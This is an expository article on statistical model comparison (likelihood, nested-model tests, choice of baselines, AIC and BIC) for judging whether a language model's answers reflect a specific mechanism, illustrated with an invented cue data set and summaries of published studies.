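# Statistical model comparison for testing whether a language model learned a specific mechanism

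## How a claim about a mechanism becomes a statistical model

Statistical model comparison is a set of methods for judging which of several probability models best explains some observations. Psychologists use it to study how people learn and choose, and more recently researchers have applied it to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. They usually do so when a language model answers a series of questions as if it followed some procedure, such as copying from the prompt, applying a rule, or keeping a running estimate of which option gives the highest reward. A simpler explanation might fit the answers just as well, for example that the language model merely favours one answer.

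To compare the two accounts, the researcher writes each as a small statistical model. The mechanism model predicts what outputs the language model would give if it used the suspected procedure. The baseline describes the same outputs without assuming that procedure. Each model assigns a probability to the observed answers, and the comparison starts from those probabilities.

A more flexible model nearly always fits the data better, so comparing fit alone is not enough. Statisticians correct for this in several ways. Information criteria add a penalty for each parameter, Bayes factors average a model's fit over the values its parameters might take, and the parametric bootstrap simulates data from the baseline to measure how much better the richer model fits when the baseline is true. All of these methods rely on a few shared concepts, the most important of which is likelihood.

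### From scores to answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, called the context, it outputs a probability distribution over its vocabulary, which gives each token's probability of coming next (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025).

The network first computes a raw score for each token, which can be any real number. The softmax function then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example with the context "The dog chased" and a vocabulary of three words, which score 2.0 ("cat"), 1.0 ("ball") and 0.1 ("car"). Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which sum to 11.22, so the probabilities are 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099.

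A decoding rule then picks a token. A greedy decoder always takes the most probable one. A sampling decoder draws at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "ball" about one time in four. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, it can pick any token with a positive probability. The chosen token joins the context and the computation runs again. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.86 (the paper gives 0.90, which is a little high), and at 2 it falls to about 0.50. In practice, a temperature of zero means greedy decoding.

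In the special case of a question with two possible answers, the researcher can compare the probabilities of those answers. Lecture slides from Stanford describe classifying a sentence as positive or negative by ending the prompt just before the verdict and checking which of the two words is more likely to come next. The probabilities carry more information than a single answer, but if the researcher can't read them directly, they can collect answers and count them.

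### The cue example

The cue example is an invented data set in which a researcher gives a language model 200 two-choice prompts and records one answer to each. Half of the prompts contain a cue, such as a remark that favours answer A.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the cue | 62 | 38 | 100 |
| Without the cue | 48 | 52 | 100 |
| All prompts | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The researcher suspects that the language model follows the cue. To test this, she has to state the procedure exactly enough that it determines an answer to every prompt, A if the cue is there and B if not. The resulting statistical model gives A probability 1 with the cue and 0 without it. A single B on a prompt with the cue would rule out this version of the statistical model, which gives that answer probability 0, and the language model answered B on 38 such prompts.

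So the procedure needs a noise term. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019), a guide for psychologists, gives a standard form for a player choosing between two slot machines. The rule is to stay with a machine that just paid out and switch if it did not. The player follows this rule with probability 1 − ε and picks at random with probability ε. A random pick lands on the recommended machine half the time, so the player chooses that machine with probability 1 − ε/2 and the other with probability ε/2. The cue rule with the same noise term has one free parameter, ε, which the researcher estimates from the data instead of fixing in advance.

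This noisy rule assumes that the language model is exactly as likely to answer A with the cue as it is to answer B without it. But a language model could well follow the cue when it is present and have no particular leaning when it is absent. The mechanism model for the cue example is therefore a looser version of the rule, with one rate of answering A with the cue and another without it. These two rates are its free parameters, and they already allow for noise because neither has to be 0 or 1. The baseline has a single rate of answering A for all prompts.

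### Likelihood and maximum likelihood

The likelihood is the probability that a statistical model gives to the observed outputs, treated as a function of the model's parameters with the data held fixed. If the answers are independent, their probabilities multiply, so a baseline with rate r gives the 200 answers, in their observed order, the probability r¹¹⁰ × (1 − r)⁹⁰.

Numbers of this kind are minute (the largest value here is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶⁰), and a computer may round them to zero. Researchers therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, one term per answer. With natural logarithms, the log-likelihood of the baseline is −138.63 at r = 0.50 and −138.66 at r = 0.60. It peaks between them at r = 0.55, which is the observed share of A, 110 out of 200. Choosing the parameter values at the peak is the method of maximum likelihood, and for simple rates the peak always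 lies at the observed proportion:

baseline: 110 × ln 0.55 + 90 × ln 0.45 = −137.63

The mechanism model has its peak at 0.62 with the cue and 0.48 without it:

mechanism model: 62 × ln 0.62 + 38 × ln 0.38 + 48 × ln 0.48 + 52 × ln 0.52 = −135.64

Log-likelihoods closer to zero mean a better fit. The mechanism model's best fit has a log-likelihood 1.99 higher than the baseline's best fit, so it makes the observed answers about 7.3 times as probable.

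### Nested models and the likelihood-ratio statistic

Two models are nested if one of them is the other with some parameters fixed. In the cue example, the rate is r without the cue and r + d with it. The mechanism model leaves both r and d free, and the baseline is the same model with d fixed at zero, so the two are nested.

The noisy rule and the baseline are not nested. Each has one free parameter, but the noisy rule requires the two rates to add up to one, while the baseline requires them to be equal. They overlap only when both rates are 0.5, which is a coin flip. Fitted to the same answers, the noisy rule has a log-likelihood of −136.66, since 114 of the 200 answers agree with it. That beats the baseline by almost one unit with the same number of parameters, but the standard theory for nested models cannot tell us whether that difference is large.

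For nested models there is such a theory. It uses the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the difference between the two models' maximised log-likelihoods. In the cue example this is 3.97 (from the unrounded values). Wilks (1938), in *The Large-Sample Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio for Testing Composite Hypotheses*, derived the statistic's large-sample distribution when the smaller model is true. As MIT's *Wilks's Theorem; A Likelihood Ratio Test for Nested Composite Hypotheses* (2015) explains, this distribution approaches a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of extra parameters in the larger model. The cue example has one extra parameter, and a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom is the square of a standard normal variable. A statistic of 3.97 therefore corresponds to a normal deviate of 1.99, and the probability of a statistic at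 least that large is 0.046 if the smaller model is true.

This p-value means that if the cue made no difference and all the assumptions held, about 46 samples in 1,000 would give a statistic of 3.97 or more. It is not the probability that the baseline is true. The result is also fragile. If one more prompt with the cue had produced a B, the statistic would be 3.42 and the p-value 0.064, above the customary threshold of 0.05.

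The result in the course notes assumes that observations are independent and that each parameter has its own effect on the probabilities, so that the parameter count includes no redundant ones. The result is also exact only in the limit of large samples. A researcher who doubts the approximation can simulate the statistic's distribution instead.

### Why the larger model never fits worse

The mechanism model was certain to fit at least as well as the baseline. With both of its rates set to 0.55, it is identical to the baseline and has the same log-likelihood, −137.63. Maximising over the two rates gives a higher value unless the two observed proportions are equal. The same argument holds for any pair of nested models and any data, whether or not cues are involved.

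Suppose the researcher splits the same 200 answers by whether the prompt's number in her file is odd or even, and finds 57 A's in one half and 53 in the other. A model with a separate rate for each half has a maximised log-likelihood of −137.47, which is 0.16 better than the baseline, even though the numbering cannot have affected the answers. When the chi-squared approximation holds, each useless parameter raises the maximised log-likelihood by 0.5 on average, so a model with enough of them can fit the data very closely. Wilson and Collins describe the limiting case, a model whose "parameters" are the choices themselves. It fits perfectly, but it doesn't explain how the choices were made or predict choices in any other setting.

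| Model of the cue data | Free parameters | Maximised log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0 | −138.63 |
| Baseline, one rate | 1 | −137.63 |
| Noisy rule | 1 | −136.66 |
| Mechanism model, two rates | 2 | −135.64 |
| One parameter per answer | 200 | 0 |

Ranking the models by fit alone would put the least useful one first. The researcher needs to know whether the mechanism model's extra parameter improves the fit more than expected by chance. One way to check is a likelihood-ratio test, if the models are nested. Another is to penalize each model for its number of parameters.

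### A procedure with a memory

In the cue example, the procedure reduces to two numbers. Most procedures that interest researchers have more steps, and the answer probabilities change from one trial to the next. In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) translated a procedure like this into a statistical model for four language models, including a version of GPT-4. The language models played slot-machine games in which the machines came in fixed groups, mostly pairs, and the prompt listed the results of earlier rounds. The researchers suspected that a language model values a payout partly by comparing it with the other payout in the same round, as people tend to do.

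The mechanism model has three parts. A value function scores each payout as (1 − ω) times its absolute value plus ω times its relative value. The absolute value is the payout's position, from 0 to 1, within the range of all payouts so far, and the relative value is its position within the current round. A learning rule moves the estimate for each machine a fraction α of the way towards the new value. A softmax multiplies the estimates by a parameter β and turns them into choice probabilities. A higher β makes the machine with the higher estimate more likely to be chosen. The softmax also includes a bias towards the machine that the prompt lists first.

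An example shows the effect of the extra parameter, ω. Suppose payouts so far have ranged from 12 to 39 dollars, and a new pair of machines pays 18 and 15. These payouts are worth 0.22 and 0.11 on the absolute scale, and 1 and 0 on the relative scale. Suppose also that both estimates start at 0.5, with α = 0.4, β = 10 and no bias towards the first machine. If ω is 0, the estimates move to 0.389 and 0.344, and the probability of choosing the better machine next is 0.61. If ω is 0.25, they move to 0.467 and 0.333, and the probability is 0.79. Given a long record of choices, we can use the likelihood to distinguish these two values of ω.

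Fixing ω at zero gives a model with absolute values only, so the two models are nested, as in the cue example. Hayes and colleagues built eight candidate models, with or without relative values, with one or two learning rates, and with one or two β parameters. They fitted each by maximum likelihood and compared them by BIC, a score that penalises free parameters. Models with relative values had the best BIC more often in four of the five games. However, the absolute-value model with two learning rates also reproduced part of the bias, although it contains no relative values. One of its rates applies to results that confirm the choice just made (the chosen machine pays more than expected, or the other machine less), and the other applies to results that go against it. If the first rate is higher, the model tends to repeat earlier choices, which often favour the machine that looked better within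 its pair. When a model without the proposed mechanism can reproduce part of the effect in this way, the comparison depends on how much of the effect it fails to reproduce.

### The small model and the network

The language models in that study ran at a temperature of zero, so the same prompt should always have produced the same answer. The small model still has a noise term, and the fitted values of β imply a fair amount of noise. This noise represents everything in the prompt that affects the answer but that the small model leaves out.

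The cue data can also be read in two ways. A rate of 0.62 could mean that the network gave A a probability of 0.62 on every prompt with the cue, and that the outputs varied only through sampling. It could also mean that the network was certain of A on 62 of those prompts and certain of B on the other 38 because of their wording. The maximised log-likelihood of the mechanism model is −135.64 in both cases. The model's two rates describe the outputs, and neither has to correspond to anything inside the network. Softmax functions can cause the same confusion. The network applies one to tens of thousands of token scores, while the model of Hayes and colleagues applies one to two or three estimates. *The Token Not Taken* notes that economists call the formula multinomial logit and use it as a standard model of choice, so its appearance in both places is no evidence that the network computes such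 estimates.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test whether a language model acts as if it held a belief, for instance about whether a patient has kidney disease. They do not test whether the network contains such a belief. For each case, they ask the language model 16 differently framed questions and assume that a single hidden number between 0 and 1 governs all the answers. If the functions linking the hidden number to the answers were flexible enough, one number could encode any behaviour, and a good fit would not be evidence for the claim. They therefore use simple functions, under which the probability of a decision can only rise, or only fall, as the hidden number rises. For the most capable language models, the number inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well, which supports the claim that these models act as if they held a belief.

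### Three claims of different reach

"The language model learned to follow the cue" can mean at least three things, and the statistic of 3.97 is more relevant to some of them than to others.

The most modest claim is that the outputs depend on the cue. Comparing a model with one rate for all prompts to a model with separate rates for prompts with and without the cue tests this claim, and the evidence for it is moderate at best. If the researcher added the cue to prompts chosen at random, a real difference between the rates is an effect of the cue, but if she found prompts that already contained it, they may differ from the others in other ways too.

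A stronger claim is that the network uses the cue by a specific procedure. In one candidate procedure, the network follows the cue on a fraction of the prompts that contain it and otherwise answers by habit, choosing A with probability 0.48. If that fraction is 0.27, the overall probability of A is 0.62. In another, the cue adds a fixed amount to the score of A before the softmax, and an amount of 0.57 gives the same 0.62. Both procedures assign identical probabilities to all 200 answers, so comparing likelihoods on these data cannot separate them. An experiment that also varied the strength of the habit might, because the two procedures would then predict different rates of A.

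Richer experiments can rule out more candidate procedures, but they still leave more than one. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had language models and people look for the one button out of four that showed red 90% of the time, while the others showed red 50% of the time. Their small model combines a memory that may fade, a softmax choice rule and fixed preferences for certain buttons. For all 38 players, it predicted held-out choices better than a baseline built from each player's own choice frequencies. Each setting of a language model counted as one player, as did the pooled humans and an optimal player. They still write that such explanations "remain behavioral", and claims about a language model's internals need separate arguments. When they looked inside one open-weight model, its activations shifted in an example game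 much as the small model predicted, which they describe as correlational evidence.

The broadest claim is that a certain kind of training produces the procedure. The cue example contains only one network, and so one outcome of training, however many prompts the researcher uses. Hayes and colleagues provide a small piece of relevant evidence by running gemma-7b, a network not fine-tuned for chat, through one of their games. With prompts that spelled out the comparisons between payouts, it chose the machine with the higher relative value 91% of the time, while an ideal player would have done so 62.5% of the time. Fine-tuning for chat is therefore not necessary for the bias, at least in that network.

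Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, went much further by varying the training itself. They studied in-context learning, in which a language model adapts to examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. They sort earlier accounts of it by whether they describe what strategy a network follows, what training leads it to follow that strategy, or how it implements the strategy. In one of their settings, they trained small networks from scratch on sequences of balls drawn from a fixed number of urns, then compared the networks' outputs with two predictors. The memorising predictor gives each urn seen in training more weight the better it matches the balls drawn so far. The generalising predictor ignores those urns and counts the balls of each type in the sequence, adding a small starting count for every type.

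Increasing the number of urns moved the outputs from the memorising predictor towards the generalising one. With an intermediate number of urns, longer training moved them back towards the memorising predictor. Because the researchers set the number of urns and the length of training, these shifts are evidence about the effects of training, which answers from a single trained network could not provide, however many were collected. The comparison used only the networks' predictions, so it leaves open how the weights carry out either strategy.

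## Choosing the simpler baseline

In the cue example, the mechanism model fitted better than a baseline with a single rate of answering A. This is evidence against the language model favouring A equally on every prompt, but not against its answers varying between prompts for some reason other than the cue. A comparison tests only the explanations the researcher includes, so how strongly a better fit supports the mechanism depends on the choice of baseline.

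### Kinds of baseline

The easiest baseline to beat is chance, which for two answers is a coin flip. Suppose a second language model answered A on 90 of the 100 prompts with the cue and on 90 of the 100 without it. The mechanism model would reach a log-likelihood of −65.02 on these answers, against −138.63 for the coin flip, even though the cue made no difference. A baseline that gives A a probability of 0.9 on every prompt would also reach −65.02.

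That single rate represents an overall response bias, a tendency to give the same answer regardless of the question. Some common measures of fit already include such a baseline. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, asked more than 20 language models to judge probabilities in 11 causal problems, in which two causes could each produce the same effect. They fitted a small causal model to ten problems at a time, predicted the judgments on the eleventh, and scored the predictions by R². A score of 0 means the predictions are no better than predicting the average judgment every time, so a high R² shows that the language model is not just repeating one answer, but it does not show that the causal model would beat a simpler rule, such as raising the estimate for every cause that is present.

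A language model learns by predicting text, so it tends to give common wording a high probability. A frequency baseline therefore predicts the answers from counts of words or phrases, ideally in the model's training text.

The researcher can also compare the mechanism model with a copy that lacks only one part. If the copy fits worse, that is evidence for the missing part. The absolute-value model of Hayes and colleagues is such a copy. In the cue example, removing the cue from the mechanism model leaves a single rate, so the copy is the same as the response-bias baseline.

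A rival mechanism is a complete alternative procedure, often as elaborate as the suspected one. Showing that the suspected mechanism fits better than a rival is more informative than showing that it beats chance. But the better of the two can still fit the data poorly, so it makes sense to include a response-bias baseline too. For claims about a network's internals, researchers also use networks with randomised weights as baselines.

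### A frequent phrase in the cue example

Suppose the researcher rereads her prompts and notices a phrase that is common in training text, where it usually leads to something like answer A. The phrase appears in 80 of the 100 prompts with the cue and in 20 of the others. She counts the A's again:

| | With the phrase | Without the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| With the cue | 52 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| Without the cue | 13 of 20 | 35 of 80 |

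When the phrase is present, the language model answers A 65% of the time with or without the cue. When the phrase is absent, the model answers A 50% of the time with the cue and 44% without it. If we ignore the cue, the rates are 65% with the phrase and 45% without it. From these two rates alone, we would expect 61 A's with the cue and 49 without it, very close to the observed 62 and 48.

| Model of the cue data | Free parameters | Maximised log-likelihood |
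|---|---|---|
| One rate | 1 | −137.63 |
| Cue only | 2 | −135.64 |
| Phrase only | 2 | −133.56 |
| Cue and phrase, each adding a fixed amount to the score of A | 3 | −133.49 |
| A separate rate for each cell | 4 | −133.43 |

The phrase-only model makes the observed answers about eight times as probable as the cue model does, with the same number of parameters. Giving each of the four cells its own rate adds only 0.25 to the likelihood-ratio statistic, although two useless parameters would add about 2 on average. Removing the cue from the three-parameter model lowers the statistic by 0.13, while removing the phrase lowers it by 4.30, so the apparent response to the cue was an effect of frequency.

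The cue could still have some effect of its own. Only 40 of the 200 prompts contain either the cue or the phrase without the other, so the data separate their effects poorly. With the phrase held fixed, an approximate 95% interval for how much the cue adds to A's score runs from −0.6 to 0.8, which includes the 0.57 that would have explained the original difference.

More prompts of the same kind would narrow the interval slowly. Putting the phrase in half of the prompts with the cue and half of those without it would work better. Adding the cue to randomly chosen prompts would also help, since an 80 to 20 split would then almost never arise by chance. But random assignment doesn't help if the wording of the cue contains the phrase.

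Another option is to design a task in which frequency leads to the wrong answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages to several language models, with features that are rare or unattested in real languages. A language model that only reproduced common patterns would fail these tasks, so success is evidence that a model used the description. The results varied across models. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that some do form abstractions, but they also found that superficial plausibility strongly constrained the output.

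### Frequency in real text

Real tests can contain phrases like the one in the cue example. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) looked for them in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained logistic regressions, which add up a weight for each feature of a prompt, to predict the correct answer. Most of the features were n-grams, in this case single words or word fragments and adjacent pairs of them. An alternative set, which measured readability and variety of vocabulary, was the best choice on 9 of the 19 benchmarks.

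These simple classifiers predicted the correct answers well on some benchmarks and no better than chance on others. That shows where a shortcut exists, but not whether language models use it. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore compared language models' accuracy on questions the classifier got right with their accuracy on questions it got wrong. Where the classifier did well, many language models were more accurate on the questions it got right, but there were enough exceptions that the researchers call the evidence inconclusive. To test a particular mechanism, a researcher could train the same kind of classifier to predict the language model's answers, whether or not they are correct, and compare its likelihood with that of the mechanism model.

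With a good measure of frequency, one regression can include both explanations. Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, did this for pairs of nouns joined by "and". English speakers say "bread and butter" far more often than "butter and bread". They also have general preferences, such as putting short words before long ones, which guide them when a pair is rare. The researchers tested whether language models rely on such abstract preferences or only on how often each order occurs in text.

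They took 594 pairs and eight language models, with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters. For each pair they computed the logarithm of the odds that the language model gives to the alphabetical order over the reverse. They then regressed this number on the following:

- the abstract preference for the alphabetical order, which an earlier model had estimated from sound and meaning
- the observed preference, meaning the share of the pair's occurrences in a large collection of text that are in alphabetical order
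- the pair's overall frequency, and its interactions with the two preferences

Both preferences run from −0.5 to 0.5, so their coefficients are comparable. The coefficient for observed preference lay between 3.07 and 5.64 in all eight language models. The coefficient for abstract preference lay between −0.89 and 1.11, and its 95% interval always included zero. In Llama-3 70B, the largest of the eight, moving from the bottom of the observed scale to the top multiplies the odds by nearly 150 for a pair of average frequency. The same move on the abstract scale multiplies them by about 1.1.

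Houghton and colleagues conclude that the ordering preferences come "exclusively" from experience with each pair. The estimates for some of the language models are too imprecise to support this conclusion. In Llama-2 7B, the interval for abstract preference runs from −0.40 to 2.91, with an upper end close to the coefficient for observed preference (3.07). The two predictors are also hard to separate, for the same reason as the cue and the phrase. People with abstract preferences wrote the text, so frequent orders will often be the ones those preferences favour.

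The researchers also note that the language models had probably seen most of these pairs during training. A network might have learned the abstract preferences but apply them only to new pairs, which this experiment could not detect. Pairs that never occur in the training text would be a better test.

Later work suggests that frequency does not fully explain models' word-order preferences. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models in several languages reliably favour the order that is more common in text, but match the strength of that preference less consistently. A frequency baseline can therefore pick the right order almost every time and still assign poor probabilities. Comparing likelihoods would reveal this problem, which counting correct predictions would miss.

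### Rules against analogies

Comparing a model against a rival mechanism is only useful on cases where the two mechanisms predict different things. *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a language model forms new words by rule or by analogy with words it has seen. Earlier studies had mostly looked at regular patterns such as subject–verb agreement, for which both accounts make the same predictions. Hofmann and colleagues instead chose English nouns formed from adjectives, such as "availability" from "available" and "selfishness" from "selfish". Adjectives ending in -able and -ish are very regular in which noun suffix they take, while those ending in -ive and -ous vary.

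In their November 2024 preprint, Hofmann and colleagues studied GPT-J, a language model whose training text is public, and trained two small models on adjective–noun pairs from that text. The rule-based model, the Minimal Generalization Learner, merges pairs of words into increasingly general rules and applies the most accurate rule that fits a new adjective. The analogical model, the Generalized Context Model, stores all the pairs and chooses the noun ending whose stored examples are, in total, most similar to the new adjective. Each came in two versions, one counting every distinct word once ("types") and one counting every occurrence ("tokens").

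The test words were 50 invented adjectives for each ending, none of which occurs in the training text. Using 12 different prompts, the researchers checked which noun GPT-J gave the higher probability. On the regular endings, all four small models agreed with GPT-J equally often, 89.3% of the time for -able and 99.7% for -ish. On the variable endings they differed:

| Share of GPT-J's choices matched | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens |
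|---|---|---|---|---|
| -ive | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.622 | 0.688 |
| -ous | 0.657 | 0.613 | 0.610 | 0.703 |

For example, the models predict different nouns for the invented adjective "pepulative". The rule-based model has a strong rule for words ending in -tive and predicts "pepulativity". The token version of the analogical model gives a lot of weight to close neighbours such as "manipulative". Because "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times, it predicts "pepulativeness", which GPT-J also prefers.

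The token version of the analogical model has the best score on both endings, but its lead over the token version of the rule-based model on -ive is not statistically significant. The type version of the analogical model has the lowest score on both endings. The results therefore favour analogy over rules only when it is combined with word counts. The table also has no response-bias baseline that always gives the same ending, which would help in judging a score of 0.7.

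The researchers also tested for a hybrid in which GPT-J uses rules for regular endings and analogy for the rest. They took real adjectives with only one attested noun and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred that noun to the unattested one. If a rule produces the noun, its frequency should not matter. GPT-J's preference was stronger for frequent nouns with every prompt and every ending, including the most regular endings. This is good evidence against rules whose outputs the network never stores. However, a network with both a rule and a memory of common words would show the same effect. The invented adjectives in -able and -ish cannot rule out such a network because the small models all agree on them.

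### Removing one part at a time

When the mechanism model has several parts, removing each in turn can show which ones the data support. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, did this with the number game, in which a player sees a few numbers from 1 to 100 and judges which other numbers belong to the same concept. They gave 255 sets of examples to o1-mini, an OpenAI model, and compared its answers with existing human data.

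The mechanism model is Bayesian and has three main parts. The prior divides probability between rules, such as "even numbers", and intervals, such as "20 to 30". The likelihood gives the examples a higher probability under smaller concepts that contain them. For example, 2 and 8 each have a probability of 1/50 under "even numbers" but 1/6 under "powers of two from 2 to 64", so the pair is about 69 times as probable under the narrower concept. The model then averages the predictions of all concepts, weighting each concept by its probability given the examples.

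The researchers measured the misfit with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0, when the predicted and observed answers have the same distribution, to 1.

| Version of the Bayesian model | Misfit to people | Misfit to o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full, with equal weight on rules and intervals | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full, with fitted parameters | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Without the preference for small concepts | 0.33 | 0.65 |
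| Without averaging (most probable concept only) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Without averaging or prior (highest likelihood only) | 0.66 | 0.42 |

Removing the averaging nearly doubles the misfit for people, but the best fit for o1-mini comes from removing both the averaging and the prior. Only the preference for small concepts seems to matter for o1-mini. Bazigaran and Sohn conclude that it picks the concept with the highest likelihood, and they use this to explain why, unlike people, it rarely generalised from a single example.

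Copying numbers from the prompt could explain those single-example results just as well. If the only example is 15, the concept with the highest likelihood is the interval that contains only 15, so the reduced model answers yes to 15 and no to every other number. A language model that copied from the prompt would give the same answers. The reduced model improves the fit substantially on exactly these sets, where its predictions match those of copying. Larger sets are more informative because o1-mini extended rules to new numbers there, which copying would not do. However, none of the variants represents copying, and removing parts from a model can only produce simpler versions of that model.

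### When the baseline can imitate anything

A baseline with no limits, such as the model with one parameter per answer, can imitate anything, so a mechanism model's failure to beat it is little evidence against the mechanism. A comparison therefore has to penalise flexibility in the baseline as much as in the mechanism model. In the cue example, the phrase-only model beats the cue model without any extra flexibility, since both have two parameters. The model with four rates fits slightly better still, but any reasonable penalty for its two extra parameters outweighs the gain of 0.25.

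Making the baseline too rigid is also a mistake. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) followed GPT-2 small through training and measured how its predictions differed between verbs. For verbs of giving and verbs of motion, differences between the two classes appeared about 50 training steps before differences within each class. They took this as a sign that the network learns abstract classes before individual words. In their baseline, a memoriser built from word counts with 0.5 added to each count to smooth out noise, differences within each class appeared first.

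Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, varied the amount of smoothing in memorisers that learn each verb separately and have no representation of classes. With little smoothing, differences between individual verbs appeared before differences between classes, as in the original baseline. Heavy smoothing reversed the order, matching GPT-2. An idealised memoriser with no sampling noise produced the GPT-2 order in 85% of 5,400 simulated runs. This is partly because the two milestones use different criteria. Classes count as different once distances between them consistently exceed distances within them, however small both are, while verbs within a class must differ by at least a fixed amount.

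The order of the two milestones does not rule out memorisation, although it seemed to under one setting of the baseline. A memoriser that can produce either order does not strongly predict either one, and the amount of smoothing should count as a free parameter. Comparing the models over the whole course of training would also help, because a baseline can match the order of two events more easily than a long series of measurements.

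Penalties for parameters do not account for the researcher's own search for a baseline. Suppose she had found the phrase by trying 50 features of the prompts, each with a single parameter. If the features were independent and none had any effect, there would be about a 91% chance that at least one would improve on the single-rate baseline as much as the cue did. The phrase improves on it by more, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 8.14, but there would still be about a 20% chance that at least one feature would do that well. A parameter penalty would miss the other 49 features she tried because the fitted model has only two parameters.

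She can avoid this by fixing the baseline before she sees the answers, for example by choosing the phrase from counts in the training text. If she only thinks of the baseline afterwards, she can test it on new prompts. In the morphology study, Hofmann and colleagues trained their small models on the Pile, GPT-J's training text, and not on GPT-J's answers to the invented words, so neither rival model could adapt to the answers it had to predict.

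Decisions about which data to exclude need the same care. In the word-order study, a compressed version of Llama-2 13B did show an effect of abstract preferences. But it also preferred "error and trial" to "trial and error", and it repeated one phrase endlessly when asked to describe a dream house. It worked so badly that Houghton and colleagues were sensible to exclude it and use the uncompressed version. However, they looked into it after seeing the unusual result. A check on text quality before the analysis would have excluded it whatever the result.

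## Information criteria and cross-validation

The cue model fits better than the single-rate baseline, but it has one more parameter. Information criteria, which apply a fixed penalty per parameter, are used to judge whether the improvement in fit is large enough to justify the extra one. The two most common, AIC and BIC, use different penalties because they estimate different quantities.

### AIC and the prediction of new answers

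The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which Hirotugu Akaike introduced in 1973, estimates how well a fitted model would predict a new data set of the same size from the same source. It measures this by the expected out-of-sample log-likelihood, which is the log-probability that the fitted model gives to new answers, averaged over the answers that the true process could produce. The researcher only has the log-likelihood of the old answers, which overestimates how well the model would predict new ones because she chose the parameters to fit the old answers.

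The baseline in the cue example shows where the optimism comes from. Suppose the language model answers A half the time and the 110 A's came up by chance. The fitted rate of 0.55 gives the observed answers a log-likelihood 1.00 higher than the true rate does. On 200 new answers, its log-likelihood would be 1.01 lower than the true rate's on average. The fit therefore overstates the baseline's performance by about 2. The average overstatement is smaller because most samples would have closer to 100 A's. Averaged over all samples, the gain on the old answers and the loss on new ones are each about 0.5, so the overstatement is about 1.

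The same argument works for any number of parameters. In a large sample the log-likelihood is close to a parabola near its peak, and the estimates scatter around the best parameter values in a roughly normal distribution. Each parameter then adds 0.5 on average to the fit on the old data and takes 0.5 from the expected fit on new data. With k parameters, the maximised log-likelihood is too high by about k. Subtracting k and multiplying by −2, which is a convention, gives

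AIC = −2 × (maximised log-likelihood) + 2k

This derivation assumes independent observations, a large sample and a regular model. A model is regular if a single set of parameter values fits the true process best, that set is not at the edge of the allowed range, and any small change in the parameters changes the predictions. The model must also be close to the true process for the two halves to add up to 1. If the model is badly wrong, the right penalty can be larger or smaller.

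In small samples AIC penalises too little. A corrected version, AICc, adds another term:

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

In the cue example, which has 200 answers, the correction is only 0.02 for the baseline and 0.06 for the cue model. It would be 11.6 for a model with ten parameters fitted to 30 answers. Statisticians derived the formula for linear regression with normally distributed errors, so it is only approximate for two-choice answers.

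### BIC and the average likelihood

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, is derived from the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data under a model averaged over the prior. The prior is a distribution that describes how plausible each parameter value is before seeing the data. A flexible model has many parameter values that fit the data badly, so its average likelihood is far below its maximum.

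The Laplace approximation estimates this average by treating the likelihood as a bell curve around its peak, with an area proportional to its height times its width. Take the baseline with a prior that makes all rates from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Only rates within several percentage points of 0.55 fit the 200 answers well, and the average likelihood is about 0.09 times the peak. With four times as many answers, the curve would be half as wide. In general the width for each parameter shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which lowers the logarithm of the average by half of ln n per parameter:

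log marginal likelihood ≈ maximised log-likelihood − (k/2) × ln n + terms that do not grow with n

Dropping the last terms and multiplying by −2 gives

BIC = −2 × (maximised log-likelihood) + k × ln n

BIC drops the prior, among other terms, so a researcher can compute it without choosing a prior. Dropping these terms leaves an error that does not shrink as the sample grows. Bayes factors avoid this error by averaging the likelihood over the prior directly.

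BIC needs the same assumptions as AIC about sample size, regularity and independence. Researchers also use BIC to look for the true model, which requires assuming that the true model is among the candidates. Under these assumptions, the probability that BIC selects the true model approaches 1 as the sample grows. If the true model is not a candidate, BIC can at best find the candidate closest to it.

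### Two verdicts on the cue example

| Model of the cue data | Free parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one rate | 1 | 277.26 | 280.55 |
| Cue only | 2 | 275.28 | 281.88 |
| Phrase only | 2 | 271.12 | 277.71 |

AIC favors the cue model by 1.97 (AICc by 1.93), while BIC favors the baseline by 1.325. The cue model has one extra parameter, so AIC favors it when the likelihood-ratio statistic is above 2, and BIC favors it when the statistic is above ln 200, or 5.30. The statistic here is 3.97, between the two thresholds.

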